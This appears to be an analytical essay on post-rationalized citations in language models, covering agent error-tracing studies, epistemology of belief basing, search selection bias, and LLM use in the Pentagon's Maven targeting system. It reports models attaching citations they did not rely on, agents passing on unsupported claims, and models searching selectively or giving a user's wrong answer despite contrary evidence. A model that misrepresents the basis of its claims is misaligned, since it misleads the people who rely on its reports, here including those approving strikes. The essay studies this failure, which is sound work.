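*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems, TrajectoryKit, AI-Q and MS-Agent. In one AI-Q run, a search tool summarized several articles about the US Space Force and added a commitment to share data that none of them contained. The researcher agent repeated the commitment and attached the articles' URLs. The orchestrator included a version of it in the report with the same citations. Both agents accurately represented what they had received, but the report cited real articles that did not support the claim.

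The researchers sampled sentences from each agent's work and checked them against that agent's input. They also traced errors in the final reports back to an agent:

| System and agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q: researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q: planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q: orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
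| MS-Agent: searcher's summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: reporter, which drafts the text | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent: orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit: searcher's summaries | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

The orchestrators' large shares partly reflect how the tracing worked. Hirsch and colleagues worked backward from the final report and stopped at the first agent they found that had made a mistake. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator was blamed. The right-hand column therefore probably understates how much earlier agents contributed. Some of the earlier agents' mistakes also never reached the report.

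The systems made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved missing or incomplete citations, or reliance on uncited notes. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, the share was 99%, and some of its citations pointed to internal notes that a reader could not open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were claims that the agent's input did not support, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

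One AI-Q example looks very much like post-rationalization. The orchestrator made claims about Japanese consumers that were not in the material it had received, but some of them appeared on the page it cited. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about the subject. If so, it drew the claims from that information and attached a source that happened to support some of them.

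The study covered only 20 questions, and the automated judge agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. The systems also used different models for different jobs. AI-Q, for example, used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a much smaller model as its researcher, so the error rates cannot separate the effects of the division of work and the choice of model.

### Which causes have the best support

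The following ranking puts the most weight on experiments that changed one factor and measured its effect on claims or citations:

1. The model can produce the claim from memory. Altering facts in the documents showed this directly in several models, which then usually cited the documents anyway. The evidence that memory also guides the search is mostly correlational.
2. The model chooses a source by matching words or names. Planted words moved citations in Command R+, Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents, and activation patching found a related process in Llama-3.1-8B. This explains the choice of source better than it explains where the claim came from.
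3. Agents pass on claims and citations without seeing the original pages. The logs of three systems show this happening, but most of the errors they reveal are missing or unsupported citations, not correct ones that the model did not rely on.
4. The order of the documents affects which one the model cites. Controlled tests found large effects in some settings and none in others. The evidence for layout alone is weaker because its effect reversed when researchers repeated the test.
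5. Training rewards correct answers without checking the citations. The *MedAgent-R1* experiment found more missing and unsupported citations after such training, but Khan and Bhuyan found no consistent change in how often citations followed planted words.
6. The model answers and cites through partly separate processes. This could explain several of the other results, but the direct evidence comes from one small model whose answering process remains unmapped.
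7. The model fails to combine memory with what it reads. The evidence from *FACTUM* is correlational, and it concerns whether citations support their claims, not whether the model relied on the cited documents.

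## If the cited document supports the claim, does it matter whether the model used it?

A post-rationalized citation can still lead to a page that supports the claim. Whether it matters that the model didn't rely on that page depends on why the reader needs the citation.

### The case that support is enough

Someone who reads in a model's answer that a bridge opened in 1951 usually wants to know the date, not how the model produced it. If a reliable source gives that date, the reader has a good reason to believe it. People also cite sources they didn't learn from. A doctor who has known a dose for twenty years may look up a reference only when writing a guideline, and the reference still supports the dose.

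Philosophers of science have long separated the "context of discovery", in which someone comes up with an idea, from the "context of justification", in which people test and defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper thought that how an idea occurs to someone is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. Aufrecht (2010) argues that Hans Reichenbach, whom philosophers often associate with the distinction, was contrasting scientists' actual thinking with their "cleaned-up" arguments for the public. A post-rationalized citation is part of a cleaned-up argument, since it gives a reason to believe the claim without recording how the model reached it.

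But Popper also held that anyone who takes an idea seriously must test it systematically. Looking for a document that supports a claim is a weak test, because the search may succeed even when the claim is false. So on Popper's view, a claim can begin in parametric memory, but the search for evidence should not be one-sided.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish two kinds of source. A corroborative source supports the output regardless of which model wrote it, while a contributive source affected the output. They focus on training documents, but the same test of whether the output would have been different without the source applies to retrieved documents.

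They consider corroborative sources enough for question answering and fact-checking. Paying authors whose work shaped an answer requires contributive sources, and finding the cause of a model's errors requires both. For fact-checking, they argue that one corroborating source is enough to accept a claim, provided the whole collection is current, trustworthy and free of contradictions. A collection of eyewitness reports would seldom meet that condition. They note that a claim about how well a drug works may need all the relevant studies.

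If a model recalls a fact without using the document it cites, and the document confirms the fact, the claim can have two independent sources instead of one. They are independent only if the model did not learn the fact from that document or from another text with the same origin, and readers can rarely find that out.

### The superstitious lawyer

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since Keith Lehrer proposed it in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer believes his client is innocent of the eighth because of a reading of fortune-telling cards. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence of that murder, and he recognizes that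 the proof works. But the murders are so horrific that the reasoning alone could not overcome his wish to see one killer blamed for all eight, so his belief still depends on his faith in the cards.

Lehrer thought the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the belief came only from the cards. The case still divides philosophers, as Bondy and Carter note in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*.

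Readers can largely avoid the question of whether the model used the cited document, because they need only a good reason of their own to believe the claim. A judge who follows a lawyer's proof has a good reason to think the client innocent, whatever convinced the lawyer, but if the judge only takes the lawyer's word, it matters what convinced the lawyer. Similarly, a reader who opens the document and finds the claim there can ignore how the model reached it, while a reader who only sees that there is a citation depends on whatever process produced the claim.

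Marshall Swain suggested a middle position, on which a reason can count as the basis of a belief if it would have caused the belief in the absence of the actual cause. A cited document could then count as the basis of a claim if it would have led the model to the claim had the model not already known it. Joseph Tolliver objected with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period (the time the pendulum takes to swing). She could also have calculated the length from the period, so Swain's account seems to make the period a basis for her belief about the length, although she got the length by measuring. Similarly, a document that would have led the model to a claim is not necessarily one that the model used.

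The argument that support is enough also depends on the justification being sound. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* gave models a question and its correct answer and tested whether they could explain why the answer was right. The explanations often left out key facts or used faulty reasoning, even for questions the models could answer without help. Supplying the evidence helped substantially on one of the two datasets but less consistently on the other. Since a model can give an unsound argument for a correct claim, someone still has to check the argument.

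### A search for support can hide contrary documents

A system that already favors a claim may search only for documents that support it. The reader then sees a supporting document but not the ones that contradict the claim, or the many that should have mentioned it but did not.

A coin example from *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, shows how much the way evidence is selected can matter. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results, the probability that the coin favors heads is 89%. If the speaker reports every head and leaves out the tails, then the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

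The same problem can arise with documents. The following numbers are invented, and the claim starts with a probability of 50%. Suppose that a report has a 9% chance of backing the claim if it is true and a 1% chance if it is false. An analyst picks one report without knowing its contents, and it backs the claim. Such a report is nine times likelier if the claim is true, so the probability rises to 90%:

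0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90

Now suppose that a system searches 200 documents for anything compatible with the claim and shows the reader one match. If the claim is false, each document still has a 1% chance of looking compatible by accident, perhaps because it describes another bridge with the same name. The chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the claim is true, assume a 99% chance of finding a match. The probability of the claim is then:

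0.99 / (0.99 + 0.87) ≈ 0.53

The reader sees one supporting document in both cases, but in the second it should barely change their confidence in the claim. Better documents would hardly help. Even if the search always found support for true claims, it would still find support for 87% of false ones, so the probability that the claim is true would be only 54%.

The result depends heavily on how likely a document is to match by accident. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, a match would raise the claim's probability to 98%. A claim that gives an exact time and a vehicle's registration number is therefore much less likely to match a document by accident than a vague one.

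The number of documents the system can choose from also matters. If it chose from only five reports as strong as the analyst's, a match would raise the claim's probability to 88%. But the few passages a RAG model receives were already selected from a much larger collection. If the search query contained the answer the model expected, as in HyDE, the 200-document example may be the better comparison.

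A reader who can see all 200 documents is in a much better position, because the number of matches is informative. Suppose that the matches are independent and that every document has the same chance of matching. A 99% chance of at least one match then implies a 2.3% chance for each document if the claim is true. On average, a true claim would have four or five compatible documents and a false one would have two:

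| Compatible documents among the 200 | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 92% |

With one match, the probability is 53% if the reader knows only that the search found something, but 15% if the reader sees that the other 199 documents don't support the claim. The table assumes that those documents don't contradict the claim either. Any that did would lower the probability further.

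The best reply is that the search is at fault. A model can search just as selectively and then rely entirely on what it finds, making its citations faithful but still misleading. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a public research agent on fixed collections of documents for and against 36 disputed claims. They scored each document from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. The average score of the first two documents the agent read differed from the whole collection's average by 0.57. In 49% of cases, the two averages fell into different categories (for, against or neutral).

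The researchers deliberately put one side's documents first, so ordinary searches would probably be less lopsided. In a test on medical reviews, the average difference was only 0.17. Models in that test ran four rounds of search, and one of the three document orders was the original ranking. Both results concern the documents the agents read, so even an agent that used every one of them faithfully could have reached a one-sided conclusion.

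A user's stated belief can make an agent's search more selective. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events, with equal numbers of documents supporting a right and a wrong answer. In some runs, the user said they believed the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this cut the share of runs in which the search returned any document supporting the right answer by 55.5 percentage points, and cut accuracy by 43.5 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. They detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

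The agents' keyword search may explain part of the drop, because a query that contains the wrong name tends to return documents that contain it too. The belief also came from the user. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. That condition is closer to post-rationalization, but the facts were fictional, so the agents had little relevant memory to draw on.

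A model can also find the contrary documents and still give the user's wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 did this in about 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document that supported the right answer.

### Several citations may reflect one belief

Three citations are weaker evidence for an answer if a system chose them all because they support it. Suppose an analyst picked three independent reports without knowing their contents, and all three supported a claim. If each report was nine times more likely to support a true claim than a false one, the probability that the claim is true would rise from 50% to 99.9%. Now suppose that a system searches the 200 documents from the table and shows three that support the claim whenever it can find them. It would find three for 84% of true claims and 32% of false ones, so the citations would raise the probability from 50% to only 72%. A reader who treats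 them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

A defender of unused citations can reply that if two people watched a bridge from different places and reported separately, their reports are independent however the model found them. A reader can open both and check who saw what. Using the cited documents doesn't guarantee independence either, since a model may rely on three reports that all repeat the same original source.

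This reply is right about the witnesses, but it leaves out how many reports the system searched to find them. Agreement between two separate observers is more impressive if only two people were watching than if 200 were, because a few of the 200 could easily have been mistaken. To judge the corroboration, a reader needs to know both where the reports came from and how the system chose them.

### What happens when a report is withdrawn

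Suppose a model writes that a bridge is closed and cites report A, but the agency that issued the report later withdraws it because a source made up the closure. If the model relied only on report A, the claim should disappear when the system runs again without the report. But if the claim came from the model's memory, it may come back unchanged, perhaps with a citation to another document. Staff might then take the new citation as confirmation that the claim was right.

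This matches one philosophical account of basing a belief on a reason. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason (Bondy, 2017, *Epistemic basing relation*). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies a similar standard to an assistant that decides whether something complies with regulations. If a decision cites paragraph 7 of a document, the citation is valid only if removing that paragraph changes the decision.

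This standard is too strict when a second report states the same fact, because the model should then still make the claim after the first report is removed. Repeating the claim is a warning sign only if no good evidence for it remains, as when Abbas and colleagues altered the film date in every passage.

In practice, staff can correct the claims that cite report A without knowing whether the model used the report. Each sentence that cites it has lost its stated support, so staff can search for those sentences and either delete them or find another source.

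Searching for citations to a report doesn't find claims that the report influenced but that cite something else. A model might take a bridge closure from report A, cite a general page about the bridge, and then infer that a convoy must have gone another way. A search for citations to report A would find neither claim. Finding them requires a record of what influenced the answer, or running the model again without report A and comparing the two answers. This is the strongest reason to care whether the model used a document, and it applies as much to documents that influenced the answer without being cited as to those that were cited but not used.

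### The real basis may go unchecked

If the cited document fully supports a claim, the reader does not need the model's memory, even if the claim came from it. The reader checks the document, but nobody checks the memory, which could be out of date or come from an unreliable website. But a bad basis does not make a claim false, as Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief*.

Whether the model used the document matters less for a simple fact, such as the date a bridge opened, than when the document supports only part of what the model wrote. For example, a report may describe trucks entering a depot, and the model may add that the depot was preparing for an attack. The report's account of the trucks can't justify that addition, so the reader needs to know where it came from. Rankings and overall judgments have the same problem. In Chen and Koudas's brand-name experiment, accurate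 descriptions did not explain the model's choices.

Checking support can also be difficult. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a simple fact-check may miss the point. A reader who cannot easily judge the document has to rely more on the process that produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation, but omitting it would deprive the reader of a useful source. Labeling the claim as drawn from memory and supported by a document would keep both pieces of information, provided that the system could apply the label accurately.

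Post-rationalized citations also make it harder to predict how a system will handle new material. A system can score well on familiar questions by recalling facts from its training and then finding pages that match. Those scores are weak evidence of how it will handle events that happened after its training, when it must rely on the documents. A person can verify every citation in the test and still overestimate the system. Predicting how it will do with new reports requires testing whether its claims change when the reports change.

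### Which purposes need more than support

| Purpose | Is support enough? | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a plain fact in a trusted source that the reader opens | Yes | Nothing |
| Judging how likely a disputed claim is | No | How the system searched, and what else it found |
| Counting independent sources | No | Where each report came from, and how many the system searched |
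| Correcting an answer after a report is withdrawn | Only for claims that cite the report | Which other claims the report influenced |
| Deciding whether to trust a system with new events | No | Evidence that its claims follow its documents |

Only the last two purposes require knowing whether the model used a document. When a claim is disputed or a reader is counting sources, it matters more how the documents were selected, and a faithful citation can mislead as badly as a post-rationalized one. Someone who has to approve a target nomination may have all five purposes at once and little time to open the sources.

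## Where do language models summarise and cite reports in intelligence and targeting?

The US military's best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, software for collecting intelligence, choosing targets and ordering strikes. It is built by the data company Palantir and came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

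Much of the targeting work in Maven doesn't need a language model. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and mark them with a yellow box. A user can check the label, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could carry out the strike. Language models were added later, and they are the part of Maven that could write a summary with citations.

### What the language models do

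Public knowledge of these tools comes largely from Palantir. CSIS reviewed unpublished company documentation that lists four of them:

- Maven Threads analyzes documents that users upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that have access to an organization's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets people build functions that run on language models without writing code.
- Machine-Assisted Disclosure handles requests to share intelligence with partners, and includes a policy library that uses a language model.

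Maven Threads most closely resembles the systems in the earlier experiments, since a user supplies documents and a model works from them. An analyst could presumably upload twenty reports about a depot and ask for a summary. Agent Studio's assistants may work similarly, but the descriptions don't cover how the assistants find information.

Palantir's demonstrations show what such a session might look like. A 2023 video used an invented scenario to show planned functions. In it, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary language, the assistant returned information and possible courses of action, and the analyst then moved parts of the plan forward in the same window. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described an agent that took detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. Both are Palantir's accounts of its own product, so they are better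 evidence of what the company intends than of how soldiers use it.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), gave a similar description to the journalist Katrina Manson for the book *Project Maven*. He said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, and can also look for patterns across thousands of detections from computer-vision models. When a model summarises detections, the source behind a sentence may be a label that another model produced, such as "truck" with a time and a place, rather than a report. A reader who followed a citation to that label would still need the image to know whether the label was right.

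Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the most direct statement that a language model compiles reports. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, he listed "report synthesis and generation" among the functions of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI (Fields, 2026, *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, The Hill). The list also includes military planning, logistics, personnel management and medical supply. The reports could equally be intelligence summaries or maintenance reports, and it is unclear from the phrase whether they include citations.

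### Do the models recommend targets?

Accounts differ on how close the language models come to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Anthropic's Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts but doesn't directly recommend targets.

In MIT Technology Review's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026), a defense official speaking on background described how the military might use generative AI to prioritize targets. People might give a list of possible targets to a system that the Pentagon was fielding for classified work, then ask it to analyze the information and rank them. The system could recommend which to strike first, and humans would vet the result. This account is not evidence that the military had used AI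 this way.

The two accounts can both be true, because ranking a list is different from drawing it up, and Joshi was describing Claude's existing role. The difference matters less for citations than for the debate over who decides, because a model that only summarizes reports can still attach a claim to the wrong one. But when a model ranks, checking the cited facts may not reveal what decided the order, as in Chen and Koudas's test with brand names.

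### Which companies' models have served Maven

Claude was the first language model used in this role. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and according to CSIS, Claude ran Maven's language-model functions until spring 2026. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over contract terms because Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

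Maven had changed models by September 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either.

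It is less clear when US forces began using Grok and how much it did. The main source is the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on June 15 to seek dismissal of a lawsuit against xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued over gas turbines that power xAI's data centers. The government's memorandum quotes Stanley's declaration to argue that Grok, through Maven, enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The passage doesn't give dates for the 96 hours or specify which tasks Grok performed.

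That claim is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. CSIS wrote after the war had started that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model functions "to date", and Michael has said that the Pentagon relied on a single model. Perhaps the 96 hours came later in the campaign, or Grok was already in use alongside Claude. The memorandum may also credit Grok with what Maven as a whole did. An AFP story, Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, attributes the 2,000 strikes to Maven and the gain in efficiency to Grok. Stanley made the statement under oath, which counts in its favor. But the government was arguing that a threat to Grok's power supply was a threat to national security, so it had a strong reason to stress the model's importance.

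The change of models also limits what outsiders can infer about citations. Support rates in the web studies varied widely between models, so outsiders could learn little about Claude's replacements from results for Claude. Even public tests of Grok may not apply, because the filing describes a separate "Grok Gov Model" with features that no other frontier model has.

### How much faster targeting became

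Most published figures measure speed or staffing. The main official source is Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee in May. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) adds an earlier comparison from an Army corps.

| Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven | CSIS |
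| Upwards of 13,000 targets struck within weeks, with targeting cut "from days into seconds" | Stanley |
| Time to synchronize targeting in CENTCOM's region cut from weeks to hours | Stanley |
| 20 people doing targeting work that took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003 | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| A fivefold increase in speed from language models, on top of a tenfold one from computer vision | An anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, cited by CSIS |

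Only the last row separates the effect of language models from the rest of Maven, and its only source is one unnamed official. Claude can't have contributed to the 20-person cell, because the corps had achieved this by 2022, two years before Palantir's announcement. "Days into seconds" and "weeks to hours" presumably describe different parts of the process, though Stanley's testimony doesn't define either.

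A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, so there would probably be little time to check anything that changed at the last moment. That average isn't the time anyone had to review each target, since staff can prepare many of them long before a war begins and several people can work at once.

CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its article offers no measurement of either. It bases the claim on Maven letting people validate the labels that AI systems produce. This shows that a check exists, but not how well it works at this pace.

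### How a target nomination comes together

Defense One summarizes Joshi's account of the US process in six steps:

1. A commander asks what US forces could strike in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff draw on satellite images, intercepted signals and other material to compile a database, which can list thousands of potential targets. They also keep "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
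3. A specialist known as a weaponeer works out which of the weapons on hand suits each target.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on what each strike could lead to.
5. Planning staff use the database to write a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders, which tell units what to strike.

Intelligence staff assemble most of the evidence for a nomination in the second step, so they largely decide which reports support it. Maven helps by cross-referencing public and classified material, including Defense Intelligence Agency databases. The weaponeer, the lawyer and the planners then review the proposal in their own specialties. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target, and CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans will always make the final decision to shoot.

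For air strikes, this work is part of a longer cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that target development and nomination come before choosing weapons, allocating aircraft and writing the order. The whole cycle requires 72 hours of lead time.

In an invented example, the nomination of a depot as a target could cite a satellite image of trucks, an intercepted call about ammunition, and a database entry that lists the building as a military warehouse. A reviewer can look at the image and read a transcript of the call. But somebody compiled the database entry from older reports, and it may be years out of date, as an entry apparently was before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A citation to the entry can be accurate and still not show the reviewer what an observer saw.

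Staff could plausibly use a language model in this process to summarize the reports on a target, rank a list or draft options for the commander. The public descriptions of Maven's tools fit all three uses but don't confirm which of them feed into nominations. Defense One's list also has no separate step for comparing the written rationale with the original reports. The list is short and could easily leave out a check that exists, so the omission is only weak evidence that no one makes this comparison.

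Some of the material may be hard to cite. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how AI could help with air tasking and ammunition supply, and found that much of the necessary data is in slides and spreadsheets held by individual units. A model can't retrieve a spreadsheet that nobody has connected to the system. If it takes a figure from a slide, it can cite the slide, but the slide may not show where its author got the figure.

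### Whether users can see the sources

A user who selects a target found by computer vision can look at the imagery inside the yellow box. CSIS doesn't describe a similar way to trace a sentence in a language model's answer to the report behind it. It describes plain-language questions, uploaded documents and recommendations, but doesn't mention whether sources appear beside claims. The tools may well show them, since citations are common in commercial products and a general explainer could leave them out. Palantir's documentation might settle the question, but the company hasn't published it.

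The official accounts don't measure accuracy either. Stanley's testimony gives no error rate for citations or anything else. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was now "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. Michael compared the models by speed and user preference. A commander couldn't learn from either account how often a cited report supports the sentence that cites it. The rates from web research can't substitute for this figure, because Maven's users work with different documents and possibly different versions of the models.

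At a hearing on military AI in Washington on September 16, 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio (2026) reported their testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The concern is reasonable, since a signature shows that someone approved a target but doesn't show whether they checked the evidence for it.

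The hearing was better suited to making that argument than to explaining how the software works, because none of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies Maven. According to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), they came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics center. One of them, Steven Feldstein, had earlier identified scale as the new feature of AI targeting in Iran, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

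Some basic questions were still unanswered in November, when *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and protections against civilian harm.

### Other users and other countries

Language models have also spread through ordinary staff work. By April 2025, US forces were using chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis during deployments, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, is separate from Maven and had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026. It offered Google's Gemini before adding Grok and ChatGPT in August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

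Stanley reported that the platform had deployed over 60,000 AI agents and that agents were giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. But one official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents on the platform, so access may vary between users. Another official had told their team not to bring in any product they hadn't run through AI at least once. Under such a rule, a model may have reworked a summary even if nothing on the page shows it.

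Outside the United States, the public evidence is thinner. CSIS reports that NATO allies use Maven, but it doesn't name them or say whether they have the language-model tools, so the report doesn't establish what Britain uses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments as systems that use AI to gather and analyze intelligence, usually for targeting. That description would fit computer vision or statistical scoring as well as a language model. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls military adoption of AI a global phenomenon, but military AI includes much more than language models that cite intelligence reports.

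## What would such citations do to an intelligence summary or a target nomination?

The experiments on citations used web pages, Wikipedia passages and medical papers. No public study appears to have repeated them with intelligence reports, so applying their results to a summary or a nomination is an inference. Some results probably transfer better than others.

### How far the measurements transfer

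A model can answer from parametric memory only if its training covered the subject. If a patrol saw trucks at a depot last night and filed a classified report, the model can't have learned about them in training. Claims from memory should be rarer for events like this than in the tests by Abbas and colleagues.

Summaries and nominations contain background, such as who owns a building or which weapons a unit has. Much of this is public, and a model may have learned it from web pages that are years old. It could write that a brigade uses a depot because that was true in 2019, then cite last night's report because it mentions the depot.

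The conclusion can also come from the prompt instead of the model's memory. If an analyst asks, "What evidence shows that the depot stores rockets?", the question already contains the claim, and the model only has to find a source to cite for it. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a user's stated belief narrowed the searches of some models but not others, so the effect of a leading question may depend on which model an agency uses.

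An earlier summary could have a similar effect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe decision-support systems that bring intelligence reports, briefings, planning documents and military chat messages into one knowledge base, from which users can create new reports. If staff store Monday's summary there, Tuesday's search may return it alongside the original reports. The model could then take a claim from the summary and cite one of the originals for it. A mistake in Monday's summary would then reappear with what looks like a direct citation to the evidence.

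An unsupported claim may also start with an image label. If a computer-vision model has labeled an object outside the depot "launcher", a language model may repeat the label as fact and cite a patrol report that mentions only "vehicles". The vision model may have given the label a confidence of 60%, but software may drop that figure when it passes the label on as text.

All of this is inference from how such systems work, and no public figures show how often it happens. It still affects how to test them. If a tester removes every document and the claim disappears, the reports may seem to have shaped it, but the tester also removed Monday's summary. To find out what shaped the claim, the tester would have to remove the summary and the image labels separately and reword the question so that it doesn't suggest an answer.

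### Short reports, shared names and duplicates

A field report may be only a line or two long, so a judge model or a person can read all of it and check support more easily than on a long web page. But it also leaves a lot out. If a model turns the invented line "2 veh at east gate 0540, left 0610" into "Two military trucks delivered cargo at dawn", it has added that the vehicles were trucks, were military, and delivered something. It has also assumed that 0540 is local time, although many military reports use Coordinated Universal Time. Partial support was already common in *OpenBioRQ*, and terse reports could plausibly make it more common, since a model has to fill gaps to write a full sentence.

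The small model that van Dort and Heuss studied relied heavily on matching names, which could cause more trouble in intelligence reports than in Wikipedia passages. In intercepted calls, people may go by a first name, a code name or a nickname that many men share, such as Abu Ali ("father of Ali"). English spellings of Arabic names also vary, so one man may be Mohammed in one report and Muhammad in another. A system that relies on matching names could pass over a report about the right man and cite one about somebody else. A larger model might handle aliases much better, particularly if the input includes phone numbers or a list of known aliases.

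Translation can remove an ambiguity before the text reaches the model. Persian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator who writes "he is staying at the house" may have guessed the person's sex. A model might then cite the intercept for the claim that a male commander is staying there. A reviewer who checks the English transcript will find that it matches the claim, and only someone who can read or hear the original will notice the problem.

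Military reporting also produces many near-duplicates. An agency may issue a report, correct it, quote it in a daily summary and share it with a partner that issues its own version. A model given only a few passages may then receive several versions of one report. These could crowd out a report that contradicts them, or lead the model to cite the version the agency later corrected. They would also weaken tests that remove one report at a time.

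Military systems should therefore produce fewer claims from memory than the systems in the public experiments, at least about recent events. But there is no similar reason to expect them to cite the wrong document less often, and shared names and duplicate reports could easily make them do so more often.

### An invented nomination

Suppose that staff propose to strike Building 14, a two-story workshop on the edge of a town, because they believe it stores rockets. A language model has written the rationale, and every sentence has a citation:

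| Sentence in the rationale | What it cites | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Varga, who commands the rocket unit, works at Building 14 in the evenings. | An intercepted call | "Anton Varga is at the workshop until nine tonight, same as every night. Take him the parts." |
| The building is a military storage site. | An entry in a target database | Category: military storage. Last reviewed: 2017. |
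| Two sources report that men carried long crates inside on the night of May 3. | Report A, from a partner country, and Report B, from a US agency | Both describe men carrying long crates into the workshop after midnight. |
| Armed men guard the entrance at night. | Report C, from a patrol | Two men with rifles stood at the door at 1:30 a.m. on May 5. |

A reviewer who opens the intercept sees the commander's full name, the right building and a mention of parts that could well be for rockets. But the caller is talking about a different Anton Varga, a mechanic who repairs trucks there. The reviewer might discover this by comparing the caller's phone number with the commander's known contacts, but those are in another file. The intercept doesn't support the claim, yet a judge model that compares the two texts would probably accept it. This is the same kind of mistake as giving one drug's trial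 results for another, except that here the two men share a name.

The database entry matches the sentence that cites it almost word for word. If the screen shows the review date, the reviewer can see that the entry is old, but not that the army sold the building in 2019 and a furniture maker moved in. The entry supports only the claim that someone classified the building as military storage in or before 2017, but the model wrote that the building "is" military storage. A removal test would find nothing wrong, because the model did rely on the document it cited.

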